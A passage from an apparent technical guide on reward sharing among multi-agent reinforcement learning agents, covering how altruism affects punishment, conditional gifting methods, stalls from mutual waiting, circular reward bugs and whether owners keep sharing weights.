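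The designer should therefore record each agent's base reward in the original group before adding newcomers. If some agents already free-ride on the others, the cause may be too little sharing or a lazy agent. Without these records, a designer running the selfish-partner test would mistake these problems for exploitation by the newcomers.

### How caring weakens a threat

In a repeated game with no fixed end, selfish agents can protect themselves by threatening to defect forever after a partner's first defection. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a defector gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so the threat works if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. The threat is also credible because, once each agent expects the other to defect, each does better by defecting (1) than by cooperating (0).

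At α = 0.3, this threat is no longer credible. An agent that expects its partner to keep defecting now gets 1.5 in training reward by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. It would therefore cooperate instead of carrying out the threat, and a partner that has learned this can keep defecting without being punished.

The more an agent shares, the more it loses by retaliating. A selfish agent gains 1 per round by defecting against a defector instead of cooperating, but an agent at α = 0.3 loses 0.5 and one at α = 0.5 loses 1.5. Even if one round of retaliation made a selfish partner cooperate from then on, the agent at α = 0.5 would lose 1.5 in that round and then gain only 0.5 per round (3 instead of 2.5), so it would need three more rounds to break even.

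Two agents at α = 0.3 can still deter each other from defecting with an asymmetric punishment. After one agent defects, it has to cooperate from then on while its victim defects. The offender then gets 1.5 per round and the victim 3.5, and neither gains by switching. At this level of sharing, the offender gains only 0.5 from the initial defection and loses 1.5 in each later round, so the punishment works if γ is at least 0.25. However, both agents must expect the offender to be the one that cooperates. If the victim cooperates instead and the offender keeps defecting, the offender gets 3.5 in every later round, so defecting is rewarded.

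A short punishment can work too, in which both agents defect for one round and then resume cooperating. If either cooperates too early, they defect for another round. This also needs a γ of at least 0.25. Caring therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain in principle, because it reduces the temptation to defect as well as the willingness to punish. But the agents need to remember what happened and settle on the same punishment, and they don't learn to do either from the shared reward alone.

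Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists can be easy to exploit and reluctant to punish betrayal, which makes agreements hard to enforce. An altruist may also take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. For example, an agent might eat all its apples early if it expects to share them with a partner that has wasted its own. These effects can leave everyone worse off, but they don't arise in every game. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, likewise found that altruism can improve or worsen equilibrium outcomes, and that it may make cooperation harder to sustain in infinitely repeated games.

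### When more altruism means smaller contributions

Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, found a similar conflict in a public-goods game played only once. Each person contributes an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of e²/2, and each unit of effort pays m to everyone in the group. After seeing the contributions, people can pay to punish one another.

The weight that a person puts on someone else's payoff is

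a + r × (2 × the other's contribution − 1),

where a is unconditional altruism and r is the strength of reciprocity. If someone contributes nothing, the weight is a − r, and if they contribute everything, it is a + r. When it is negative, people get satisfaction from reducing the other person's payoff. They therefore punish anyone who contributes less than

(r − a)/(2r).

More altruism lowers this threshold. Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so they contribute less as altruism increases. The range ends at a = r(1 − 2m) and is 4r² wide, unless it reaches its lower limit at a = −r. Stronger reciprocity widens the range.

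If there are ten people, with m = 0.2 and r = 0.15, the harmful range runs from a = 0 to a = 0.09.

| Altruism a | Contribution | Each person's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| almost 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

Above 0.09, everyone would contribute that much even without the threat of punishment, and altruism has its expected positive effect. In this example, though, people with no altruism who fear punishment contribute more than even those who value the others' average payoff almost as much as their own.

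Altruism also helps below the harmful range, where people contribute too little to escape punishment. If people reward high contributors instead of punishing low ones, more altruism can't reduce contributions. The harm also disappears if there is no reciprocity for altruism to weaken, and Hwang and Bowles suggest that it may disappear if the altruists and the punishers are different people. They found that in a population of selfish people and altruistic reciprocators, the harmful range widens as the proportion of reciprocators rises.

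The model assumes that people punish for retribution, not to change anyone's behaviour. Hwang and Bowles cite some support for this in humans, including a one-shot experiment in which 60% of cooperators punished defectors even though punishing couldn't reduce the difference in their payoffs. They also cite a study of American students in which a one standard deviation increase in altruism was associated with a 0.13 standard deviation decrease in spending on punishment. The effect is small but in the direction the model predicts.

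Agents that learn from the plain linear mix get no reward from retribution itself, so Hwang and Bowles's model doesn't apply to them directly. These agents punish only if doing so raises their later reward, and Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that altruism might increase this kind of punishment. But sharing also increases the reward an agent immediately loses by punishing. In five-agent Cleanup, a selfish agent loses 1 by imposing a fine, while an agent at α = 0.2 loses 3.3 in training reward (0.8 for its own loss and 2.5 for its share of the target's loss of 50). The closest match to Hwang and Bowles's reciprocators is an agent averse to having less reward than others, which can gain from fining those ahead of it.

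### Gifts that depend on the partner's conduct

One remedy is to share more with partners that help and less with those that don't. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, did this with a method called LASE, in which each agent gives away part of its reward at every step. The share that it gives to another agent is

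(value of what happened − value it expected) / [(n − 1) × (best value − worst value)].

All the values are estimates of the giver's own future reward. The expected value averages over the actions the other agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the giver thought each one was. The best and worst values are those the other agent could have caused, with everyone else's actions unchanged. If the result is negative, the giver gives nothing. Because agents see only part of the environment, each one also learns to guess what the others can see and predicts their actions from that.

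In a simplified analysis of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this becomes an easy rule. An agent that thought its partner would cooperate with probability p gives the partner a fraction 1 − p of its own reward if the partner cooperates, and nothing if the partner defects. The agent shares more when cooperation is less expected, so a partner that cooperates gets 80% if p was 0.2 but 7% if p was 0.93.

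Under this rule, a partner that always cooperates soon receives nothing, while one that cooperates half the time receives half of the agent's reward each time it cooperates. The incentive to cooperate therefore fades as cooperation becomes more common. With the payoffs that Kong and colleagues tested (1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2), the simplified analysis implies that agents stop gaining from further cooperation when both cooperate about 83% of the time.

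The trained agents did somewhat better. Each cooperated with a probability of about 0.93, while selfish agents ended up defecting. If the two agents chose independently at this rate, they would collect 93% of the maximum total. Agents with a team reward reached that maximum, so honest partners lose about 7% of the possible reward by using LASE in this game. LASE also had lower collective returns than a team reward in Coins, Cleanup and a game about clearing snowdrifts, but higher returns in a sequential Stag Hunt.

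Kong and colleagues also tested LASE with partners that don't use it. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, they put one LASE agent with an agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest share of its reward to the cleaner and the smallest to the apple collector.

They then placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners for 30,000 episodes, and compared it with a single agent that learned from the whole group's reward. The two groups reached similar total rewards, but the selfish learners exploited the team-reward agent, which did all the cleaning and earned nothing. The LASE agent avoided this because its gifts led one of the selfish learners to clean, so the LASE agent and the other two could collect apples. This test is close to the selfish-partner test, but starts with three selfish agents instead of one.

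The result depends on the selfish agents receiving the gifts as part of the reward they learn from. A designer who can't add to a newcomer's training reward can't use LASE to make the newcomer cooperate, although the LASE agent can still stop giving it gifts.

The prediction step may not be essential. Kong and colleagues also trained a version that treated all of a partner's actions as equally likely, so it kept giving to reliable partners. In Cleanup, it gave away more reward (an average gift weight of 0.457, compared with 0.346) and did only slightly worse overall.

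### Learning to reciprocate under uncertainty

Agents can also learn to retaliate without any gifts. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents with randomized reward sharing and then tested them as purely selfish agents. Each training episode begins by dividing the agents into random groups and drawing random sharing weights within each group. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights and knows how noisy its own information is.

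The idea is that an agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to judge the partner by its actions. Training also needs to include both partners worth cooperating with and partners worth resisting, and purely selfish training doesn't provide that mix once every agent defects.

In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent receives 4 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone. In a single round, cooperation is dominant when the agent's weight on its partner's reward, α, is above 1/3. With two agents, the method puts them in separate groups in half of the episodes, which makes both selfish. In the other half, α exceeds 1/3 three-quarters of the time. An agent therefore has a reason to cooperate unconditionally in about three out of eight episodes.

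Training episodes lasted ten rounds on average, and agents could see both players' last actions. Across ten runs, selfish agents settled on constant defection, while agents trained with Baker's method learned to cooperate with each other. They also learned to reciprocate, defecting more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

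- When both agents saw the same noisy weights, they ended up always defecting.
- When they had the same level of uncertainty but saw different noisy weights, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.
- When grouped agents shared reward almost equally and had no uncertainty, they never learned to reciprocate.

The second result shows why testing trained agents only with each other isn't enough. Both the reciprocal and the exploitable agents cooperated among themselves, and the difference showed only when a partner defected. Baker also found that training was much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself.

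In a three-agent version, two agents played in each round while the third watched. Baker kept the tested agent out until the last round, when it met a partner that had always cooperated or always defected with the other agent. The tested agent usually treated the partner as the partner had treated the other agent. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this. Results were weaker in a harder test, where an agent had to distinguish a former partner from a defector. In some runs, it cooperated up to 60% more with the former partner.

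These tests used partners with fixed rules, so they don't show how the agents would fare against a selfish learner that looks for weaknesses in their retaliation. The method also matched the collective returns of earlier methods in Harvest and Cleanup, but Baker reports no test with defectors in those games. Uncertainty made no difference in either game, so these agents may have learned to cooperate without learning to reciprocate.

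### What retaliation costs honest partners

Retaliation protects an agent from a defector but risks harming cooperation with honest partners. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a partner that always defects gets 14 against tit-for-tat, compared with 50 against an unconditional cooperator. The agent gets 9 by playing tit-for-tat and 0 by always cooperating. A partner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 30, so a selfish learner has a reason to cooperate.

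If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on, and their combined reward falls from 6 to 5 per round. A second mistake can leave both defecting, with a combined reward of 2. Baker raises this problem as a safety concern for agents that learn when to defect. A designer can check for it by pairing two copies of the trained agent, forcing one to defect once, and counting how many rounds pass before both cooperate again.

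Agents can also cooperate at someone else's expense. In Baker's survival game, three agents compete for food that can support only two. Agents trained with uncertainty died less often than selfish ones, but in some cases a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had teamed up against it. That pair still did worse than a fixed team of two. Training took about 3.8 million episodes per 1,000 iterations.

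In the Trust-and-Split game, Piche and colleagues found that models that learned to return good and bad treatment earned about 17% less with each other than models trained on the sum of rewards did, but about 50% more against selfish models. With these figures, the reciprocating models earn more on average once selfish models make up about half of their partners.

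## Testing for stalled action: mutual waiting and circular rewards

Prosocial agents can also do badly with identical partners. Each may hold back for the other's benefit, so neither takes a useful action. This stall can come from mutual waiting, when both agents would gain if either one acted but they have no way to decide which one should. It can also come from circular rewards, when each agent's training reward includes the other's training reward and the resulting values no longer guide either agent's actions. A designer has to find the cause before trying to fix the stall, because mutual waiting requires a way to decide who acts, while circular rewards require a different reward formula.

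### Two agents at a doorway

Two agents reach a narrow doorway at the same moment, and each either goes or waits. The first one through gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each loses 1. With the linear mix on base rewards, one agent's training reward is:

| | Partner goes | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −1 | 2 − α |
| **Wait** | 1 + α | 0 |

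At every α from 0 to 1, an agent's best reply is to go if its partner waits and to wait if its partner goes. The only pure equilibria are therefore the two in which one agent goes first, and sharing removes neither. Sharing does change which of the two an agent prefers, because each wants to go first when α is below 0.5 and wants the other to go first when α is above 0.5. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, identified this second kind of disagreement, in which each of two people wants the other to have the better part. He had to assume that it does not occur to show that pairs who give each other voluntary gifts can reach a competitive equilibrium.

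As in Chicken, agents that learn separately will usually end up with fixed places, while agents that run one policy and can't tell themselves apart have to go with the same probability, p. In the symmetric equilibrium, going and waiting are equally good:

−p + (1 − p)(2 − α) = p(1 + α), which gives p = (2 − α)/4.

| α | Both wait | Both go | One goes first | Mean base reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
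| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Some of this waiting is efficient. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 makes standstills more likely but makes collisions, which are worse, less likely. At α = 0.5 each agent's training reward is the pair's average, so the equilibrium is also the best that two agents using the same policy can do. At α = 1 the agents wait too often. They hardly ever collide, but in more than half of their meetings neither gets through.

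Selfish agents (α = 0) and over-careful agents (α = 1) earn the same mean reward, but the selfish ones lose reward mostly through collisions and the over-careful ones mostly by standing still. An evaluator therefore has to count collisions and standstills separately. The best setting of α adds only 0.06 to the mean reward here, while a pair that knew who should go first would average 1.5.

Agents that both wait can usually try again, which makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the meeting continues until at least one agent moves, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Solving for the symmetric equilibrium again gives:

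| α | Chance per step that both wait | Average steps until someone moves | Mean discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 0.86 |

The length of the standstill rises steeply with α, while the reward again looks the same at the lowest and highest α, so the length is more useful to log.

### An apple that nobody eats

Suppose two agents stand beside a single apple worth 1. Each can take it or leave it, and if both reach for it, each has an even chance of getting it. If its partner leaves the apple, an agent gets a training reward of 1 − α for taking it and 0 for leaving it. If its partner reaches for the apple, the agent gets 0.5 on average for reaching too and α for leaving it.

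Below α = 0.5, each agent always does better by reaching for the apple, so it gets eaten. Above 0.5, each agent does better by leaving the apple if its partner will reach for it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each reaches with probability 2(1 − α), so the apple goes uneaten 25% of the time at α = 0.75, 64% at α = 0.9, and always at α = 1.

At α = 1, an agent never increases its own training reward by taking the apple. If its partner leaves the apple, the agent's reward is 0 whether or not it eats. If its partner reaches for the apple, competing only reduces the chance that the partner eats, which is the only way the agent gets a reward. Nobody eating is therefore an equilibrium. One agent eating while the other abstains is also an equilibrium, because the eater gains nothing by stopping. Learning doesn't lead agents out of the equilibrium where nobody eats, because an agent that eats by accident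 gets no reward for it, while its partner is rewarded for whatever it happened to be doing at that moment.

In a group of n agents, this problem starts above α = (n − 1)/n, the weight equivalent to a team reward. Designers can avoid it by not exceeding that weight, which is another reason to stop at 0.5 with two agents, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did. In the doorway case, however, agents with a common policy can stall at any α.

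Selfish agents don't stall over the apple, because both reach for it and one gets it. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) makes the general point with a simple game-theoretic model in which altruistic preferences create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have. It also finds that agents who care about others, but less than about themselves, can produce less total welfare than selfish agents even without a coordination problem.

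Moderate care helps in the doorway example, but it can do harm in other games. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, altruism reliably raises the social payoff only where each individual's best action doesn't depend on what the others do. The paper notes that even in a symmetric two-player game with a single, symmetric equilibrium, both players can earn more when they are selfish than when they care mildly about each other.

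### Stalls among trained agents

Drivers can end up waiting for each other at merging lanes and junctions without signals. In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues applied social value orientation (SVO) to autonomous driving so that a car could predict how far another driver would give way. This helps when a car meets a driver whose preferences differ from its own. It helps less when two identical cars meet, because each correctly predicts that the other is as willing to yield as it is, but that doesn't settle which should go first.

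In the weighted formula, an angle of 60° corresponds to an α of about 0.63, so two cars at 60° would each get more reward if the other went first. Accurate predictions of human drivers don't show how often such a pair would stop for each other. A direct test would send cars running the same controller to an unmarked junction from equivalent positions, vary the angle used in the formula, and record collisions, time spent stopped and journey times.

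The clearest measured example of hesitation among the learning experiments comes from Escape Room, after Mohamed and colleagues' agents had learned to share the lever role. Given how often those agents pulled the lever on the first step, fewer than the required three would pull it about 76% of the time. The door then stays shut, and any agent that pulled loses reward and gains nothing. The agents could try again on later steps, so this was a delay and not a permanent stall, but it helps to explain why sharing the role lowered the group's total reward.

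Uniform populations at 90° did not stall completely either, since a few agents collected most of the reward. Under the angle formula, those agents still had more reason to eat than an agent at α = 1. The populations may still have stalled in some episodes, though. McKee and colleagues describe how specialised agents in uniform populations keep doing the prosocial work no matter how much their group's membership changes. If nine of 30 agents collected apples and the other 21 never did, about one in seven randomly drawn groups of five would contain no collector. A population average would hide those episodes, but counting the episodes in which apples were available and nobody picked any would reveal them.

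### Deciding who acts

The agents at the doorway lack a difference between them that both can observe, but environments often provide one. If one agent is nearer, or arrives from the right, agents that share a policy can learn that the one in that position goes first. Both must see the difference and interpret it in the same way, which can fail when each agent observes only a small area around itself.

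A designer can also add a signal, such as a random bit that picks one agent to go. Each agent then averages 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the signal, whatever the sharing weight. The signal has to be public, because two private coins only reproduce the independent choices of the symmetric equilibrium. A fixed priority by agent number also works, but the same agent always gets 2 and its partner 1. If agents can remember who went first last time, they can alternate and earn 1.5 each over time.

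Random delays can end mutual waiting without a shared signal. Suppose a built-in rule makes each agent draw a delay of 0 to 9 steps and move when the delay ends, unless the other has already moved. The agents draw the same number 10% of the time and collide. Otherwise, one goes first. The mean reward is 1.25, and the pair waits 2.85 steps on average before anyone moves. An agent free to choose its own delay might not follow this rule, because a selfish agent would want a short delay to get through first.

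Agents that would otherwise wait for each other can settle who should act if they share private information honestly. In Trust-and-Split, players could tell each other who had the winning hand. The models that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of rewards scored so close to the maximum that they must almost never have left coins unclaimed by deferring to each other.

Unequal sharing weights determine which agent acts in some of these games but not in others. If one agent has α below 0.5 and the other has α above 0.5, the first always takes the apple and the second always leaves it. At the doorway, both one-sided equilibria exist under every combination of weights, so unequal weights alone don't determine who goes first.

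Training separate policies lets agents specialise, but they can fail when their partners change. Suppose many pairs train separately, each with one agent that always goes and one that always waits. If a designer then mixes agents from different pairs at random, half of the new pairs still work, a quarter collide and a quarter wait forever. The mean reward drops from 1.5 to 0.5. A designer can detect this weakness by pairing each agent with a copy of itself, because every such pair will either collide or wait forever.

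To help confirm the diagnosis, the designer can override one agent for one step and make it go through the doorway. If the other agent promptly follows, both had the skills and the incentive to pass and were only waiting for each other. If the other agent stays put although the way is clear, the designer should look for missing skills or a fault in the training reward.

### When each agent counts the other's total

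The linear mix takes the other agents' base rewards as its inputs. A small programming mistake can change that. If the code stores each agent's training reward in the place from which its partner reads a reward, each total will include the other total, which already includes the first. Call the base rewards r₁ and r₂ and the training rewards U₁ and U₂. The mix becomes

U₁ = (1 − a)r₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = (1 − a)r₂ + aU₁.

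Putting the expression for U₂ into the equation for U₁ gives U₁(1 − a²) = (1 − a)(r₁ + ar₂). For any a below 1, dividing both sides by 1 − a² leaves

U₁ = (r₁ + ar₂)/(1 + a).

With a = 0.5 and base rewards of 4 and 1, the circular formula gives training rewards of 3 and 2, while the ordinary mix gives each agent 2.5. The circular formula is equivalent to an ordinary mix with a sharing weight of a/(1 + a), which is one third here.

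Repeated transfers produce the same numbers. Suppose an agent earns 1, keeps half and passes the other half to its partner. The partner keeps half of what it receives and returns the rest, and the two continue this way. The first agent ends up with 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.031 + … = 2/3, and its partner gets 1/3.

The difference can change the equilibrium. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary weight of α = 0.5 makes cooperation dominant, but a circular weight of a = 0.5 is equivalent to α = 0.33, which only turns the game into Chicken. With circular rewards, cooperation is dominant when a exceeds two thirds. When each of n agents counts the mean of the others' total rewards, the equivalent ordinary weight is a(n − 1)/(n − 1 + a). Five agents with a = 0.8 act as if α were 0.67, whereas an ordinary weight of 0.8 would give them a team reward.

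As *a* approaches 1, the formula approaches a team reward and never goes past it. But at exactly 1, the base rewards drop out and both equations reduce to U₁ = U₂, which any pair of equal numbers satisfies. In the version with transfers, the agents pass all their reward back and forth forever and neither keeps any. Eating an apple or colliding in a doorway changes neither agent's total, so the agents have no basis for choosing one action over another.

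Peysakhovich and Lerer, Hughes and colleagues, McKee and colleagues, and Baker all calculated the shared part of each agent's reward from base rewards, so their learning experiments don't test circular sharing. The other experiments on prosocial agents in the preceding sections don't test it either. The evidence comes from economic theory about people whose happiness depends on one another's happiness. The claims below about learning agents are deductions from that mathematics.

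### Weights that grow and then change sign

Circular rewards become more dangerous when an agent adds the other's total to its full base reward:

U₁ = r₁ + bU₂ and U₂ = r₂ + bU₁.

For any b other than 1, the solution is U₁ = (r₁ + br₂)/(1 − b²).

| b | Weight on own base reward | Weight on partner's base reward | Total for each agent if both earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |
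| 0.99 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 100 |
| 1 | – | – | no solution |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |

When b is below 1, this formula expresses the same preferences as the circular mix with a = b, because both count the partner's base reward b times as much as the agent's own. They differ only in scale. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, identifies in general which changes to such a system preserve the resulting preferences. But the scale matters for a learning algorithm, as it does when a designer sums the others' rewards instead of averaging them.

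At b = 1, the equations have no solution unless the base rewards add up to 0. For example, if both agents earn a base reward of 1, each agent's total would have to be 1 more than the other's. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) takes this example from a 1983 work by the economist Pearce.

When the weight b is above 1, the equations have a solution again, but with the signs reversed. Ray and Vohra call the result for b = 2 "absurd" because the equations describe two people who enjoy their own goods and each other's happiness, yet the solution makes both happier when either has less. Suppose each agent has its own apple tree and can't affect the other's harvest. With b = 2, an agent that picks an apple reduces its own training reward by one third and its partner's by two thirds. Both learn to leave the fruit on the trees, so the group stalls where even selfish agents would do perfectly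 well. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant for the same two agents, even though they supposedly care about each other twice as much as about their own rewards.

Hostility can have a similar effect. Ray and Vohra give an example, credited to Bergstrom, of two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, who each enjoy up to 1 unit of whiskey but subtract twice the other's happiness from their own. Solving the two equations shows that each man's happiness equals −1/3 of his own whiskey plus 2/3 of the other's. Each therefore drinks nothing and ends up with a happiness of 0. If both drank their fill, each would get 1/3, so unlike the two affectionate agents, they would be better off even by their own measure if they acted.

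### The condition for any number of agents

For n agents, let B be the table of weights in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's total, with zeros on the diagonal. Writing the rewards as columns of numbers, the system is

U = r + BU, so U = (I − B)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. If the effects die out, the inverse equals I + B + B² + B³ + …. The first term is each agent's own base reward, the next is what it gets from its partners' base rewards, and the later ones are echoes that have passed through more and more agents.

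When all the weights are zero or positive, this sum is finite exactly when every eigenvalue of B is smaller than 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplying by B scales some combination of rewards, so under this condition the echoes eventually shrink toward zero. Every entry of the inverse is then zero or positive, so no agent's training reward falls when any agent earns more.

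A simpler check is to add up the weights in each row of B. If every total is less than 1, the system is safe. The matrix I − B is then dominant-diagonal, meaning that each diagonal entry is larger than the other entries in its row combined, ignoring signs. Bergstrom shows that the theory of such matrices can be used to study well-behaved systems of this kind. A system with a row that totals more than 1 can still be safe. With two agents, the product of the two weights must be less than 1. If one agent puts a weight of 3 on the other's total and the other puts 0.2 on the first's, the product is 0.6, so every resulting weight is finite and positive.

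Adding agents can make a safe system unsafe. Suppose each agent puts a weight of 0.3 on every other agent's total. In a group of four, each row adds up to 0.9, and if all four earn 1, each has a total of 10. A fifth agent raises the row sum to 1.2, and if all five earn 1, solving the equations gives each a total of −5. Agents are now penalized for earning reward, even though the weight hasn't changed. Putting the weight on the mean of the others' totals avoids this, because each row then adds up to b however many agents there are.

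Nonlinear formulas create another problem, because the same actions can have several consistent sets of totals. Ray and Vohra give an example in which each person's happiness is the square root of the other's. Both can have a happiness of 0 or both can have 1, and the equations don't determine which. If a program repeatedly recalculates the totals, they approach 1 from any positive starting value but stay at 0 if they start there. A designer who applied a fairness formula with powers or logarithms to totals would have to check for multiple solutions.

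### Totals that update at each step

A program may never solve these equations at all. It may simply add b times the partner's total from the previous step to each agent's new base reward. If both agents earn 1 at every step and start from 0, their totals run as follows:

| b | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | approaches 2 |
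| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | grows ever faster |

At b = 0.5 the updates lead to the solution in the earlier table, but at b = 2 they never come near the solution of −1. Pearce, whom Ray and Vohra quote, used this mismatch to argue that such a solution does not describe a plausible process of adjustment. The fault also appears differently depending on the code, because a program that inverts the matrix trains agents to avoid reward, while one that updates step by step produces totals that grow without bound.

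Even when b is below 1, the updates spread each reward over time. Suppose b = 0.5 and one agent eats a single apple. Its total reward is 1 at that step, its partner's is 0.5 at the next, its own is 0.25 at the one after that, and so on. These add up to about 1.33 for the agent and 0.67 for its partner, which matches the solved formula. But the later parts of the reward arrive while the agents are doing something else, so a learner has a harder time connecting them with the apple.

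At b = 1 the echo never fades, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the apple eventually adds about 50 to each agent's discounted return. Because that number is finite, a designer who looked only at the discounted return might not suspect a fault. In the circular mix with a = 1, by contrast, each agent receives only the other's previous total, so if both totals start at 0, they stay at 0 throughout training, whatever the agents do.

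Capping the totals stops them from exploding, but it can remove the information that the agents need. Suppose b = 2 and every total is limited to between −10 and 10. If both agents earn 1 at every step, the totals reach the limit within four steps. From then on, each agent receives its base reward plus 20, cut back to 10. Picking an apple, picking none and colliding all give the same training reward, so neither agent has any reason to act. The equations also no longer have a unique solution, since totals of 10, −1 and −10 all satisfy them when both agents earn 1. Ray and Vohra likewise observe that the system describing their two enemies loses its unique solution when it is bounded.

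### An efficiency theorem with a narrow scope

The central result of *Games of Love and Hate*, by Ray and Vohra, is that every equilibrium of the games it studies is Pareto optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. This might seem to recommend circular rewards. The proof covers love between players, hate between them and any mixture of the two. It requires each player's total to vary continuously with the others' totals. Every combination of actions must also produce a unique, bounded set of totals, even when some players' totals are held fixed.

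The most important restriction for reward sharing is that other players' actions may affect a player only through those players' payoffs. This rules out Harvest, Cleanup and the doorway, where the partner's decision to go directly changes what an agent gets by going. In a game that qualifies, with the linear formulas above and b below 1, an agent maximises its total by maximising its own base reward, as a selfish agent would, so there is no dilemma for sharing to solve. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, extended the efficiency result under different assumptions and found that each player's strategy in such an equilibrium is locally dominant, meaning that it is better than nearby alternatives whatever the others do.

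Ray and Vohra also show a problem with putting a Prisoner's Dilemma into this form. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a cooperator's total depends only on its partner's total, the cooperator must get 3 when the partner has 3, and 1 when the partner has 4. Mutual defection, which gives each player 2, is an equilibrium, so a player that switched to cooperating while its partner's total stayed at 2 could get no more than 2. But if the partner's total were extremely low, the rule against explosions would put the cooperator's total above it. Since the cooperator's total varies continuously with its partner's, the two must be equal at some value of 2 or less.

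Mutual cooperation then has two consistent results, 3 for each player or that lower number for each, so the requirement of a unique result fails. Ray and Vohra can restore uniqueness only with a formula that jumps at certain totals. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect circular sharing to remove an inefficient equilibrium from an ordinary social dilemma.

### Finding a circular reward in the code

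A designer can detect circularity before training with an episode in which one agent earns a base reward of 1 at a single step and nobody earns anything else. For two agents and a weight of 0.5, the three ways of computing the mix leave different traces:

| Method | Agent that earned 1 | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mix on base rewards | 0.5 at that step | 0.5 at that step |
| Circular mix, solved at once | 0.67 at that step | 0.33 at that step |
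| Circular mix, updated each step | 0.5, then 0.125 two steps later, and so on | 0.25 one step later, then 0.06 two steps after that, and so on |

The designer should repeat the check with the full number of agents, since a weight that is safe with four can have the opposite effect with five. Smoothing can also make one reward appear at several steps, so it has to be off during the test. If the trace matches the linear mix and the agents still stand idle, the cause lies elsewhere. Forcing one agent to act will then show whether they are waiting for each other.

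## Testing whether sharing lasts when agents can change it

In most of the schemes described so far, the designer fixes the sharing weights. But if the agents have different owners, each owner can change their own agent's weight. Agents that learn how much reward to give can also learn to stop giving. In either case, sharing lasts only if no owner or agent can gain by changing it.

### The choice of weight as a game

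Suppose two owners each set their agent's α to 0 or 0.5. The agents then learn to play each other, and each owner receives their own agent's base reward. The table shows one owner's reward in the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Stag Hunt where hunting together gives 2, foraging 1 and hunting alone −2. The Stag Hunt figures are based on the earlier calculation with random starting beliefs and on the assumption that half of the cases that depend on the learning rule end in joint hunting.

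| Game | Own α | Other owner chooses 0 | Other owner chooses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.63 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owners face the same dilemma as their agents did. Each does better with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses, so both choose 0 and each gets 1. In the Stag Hunt, an owner does better by choosing 0.5 even if the other doesn't, as Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem suggests. (These figures leave out any reward lost during training.)

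An agent that judges a change to its sharing weight by its current training reward can reach the opposite conclusion from an owner who judges it by base reward. If one of two agents at α = 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma became selfish, the base rewards would change from 3 and 3 to 5 and 0. Its owner would gain 2, but the agent's current training reward would fall from 3 to 2.5, so by that measure it should keep its weight. To predict whether sharing will last, a designer has to know which of these rewards will be used to judge the change.

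In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, owners can have no incentive to change a moderate sharing weight. With payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 0, agents at α = 0.25 do whatever their partner does, so two of them can settle on cooperating and earn 5 each. If one owner then switches to α = 0, its agent starts defecting, the partner learns to defect too, and the owner gets 2. The owner gains from switching only if the partner has stopped learning and keeps cooperating, which would give the selfish agent 6 in every round.

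### Whether others can see the weight

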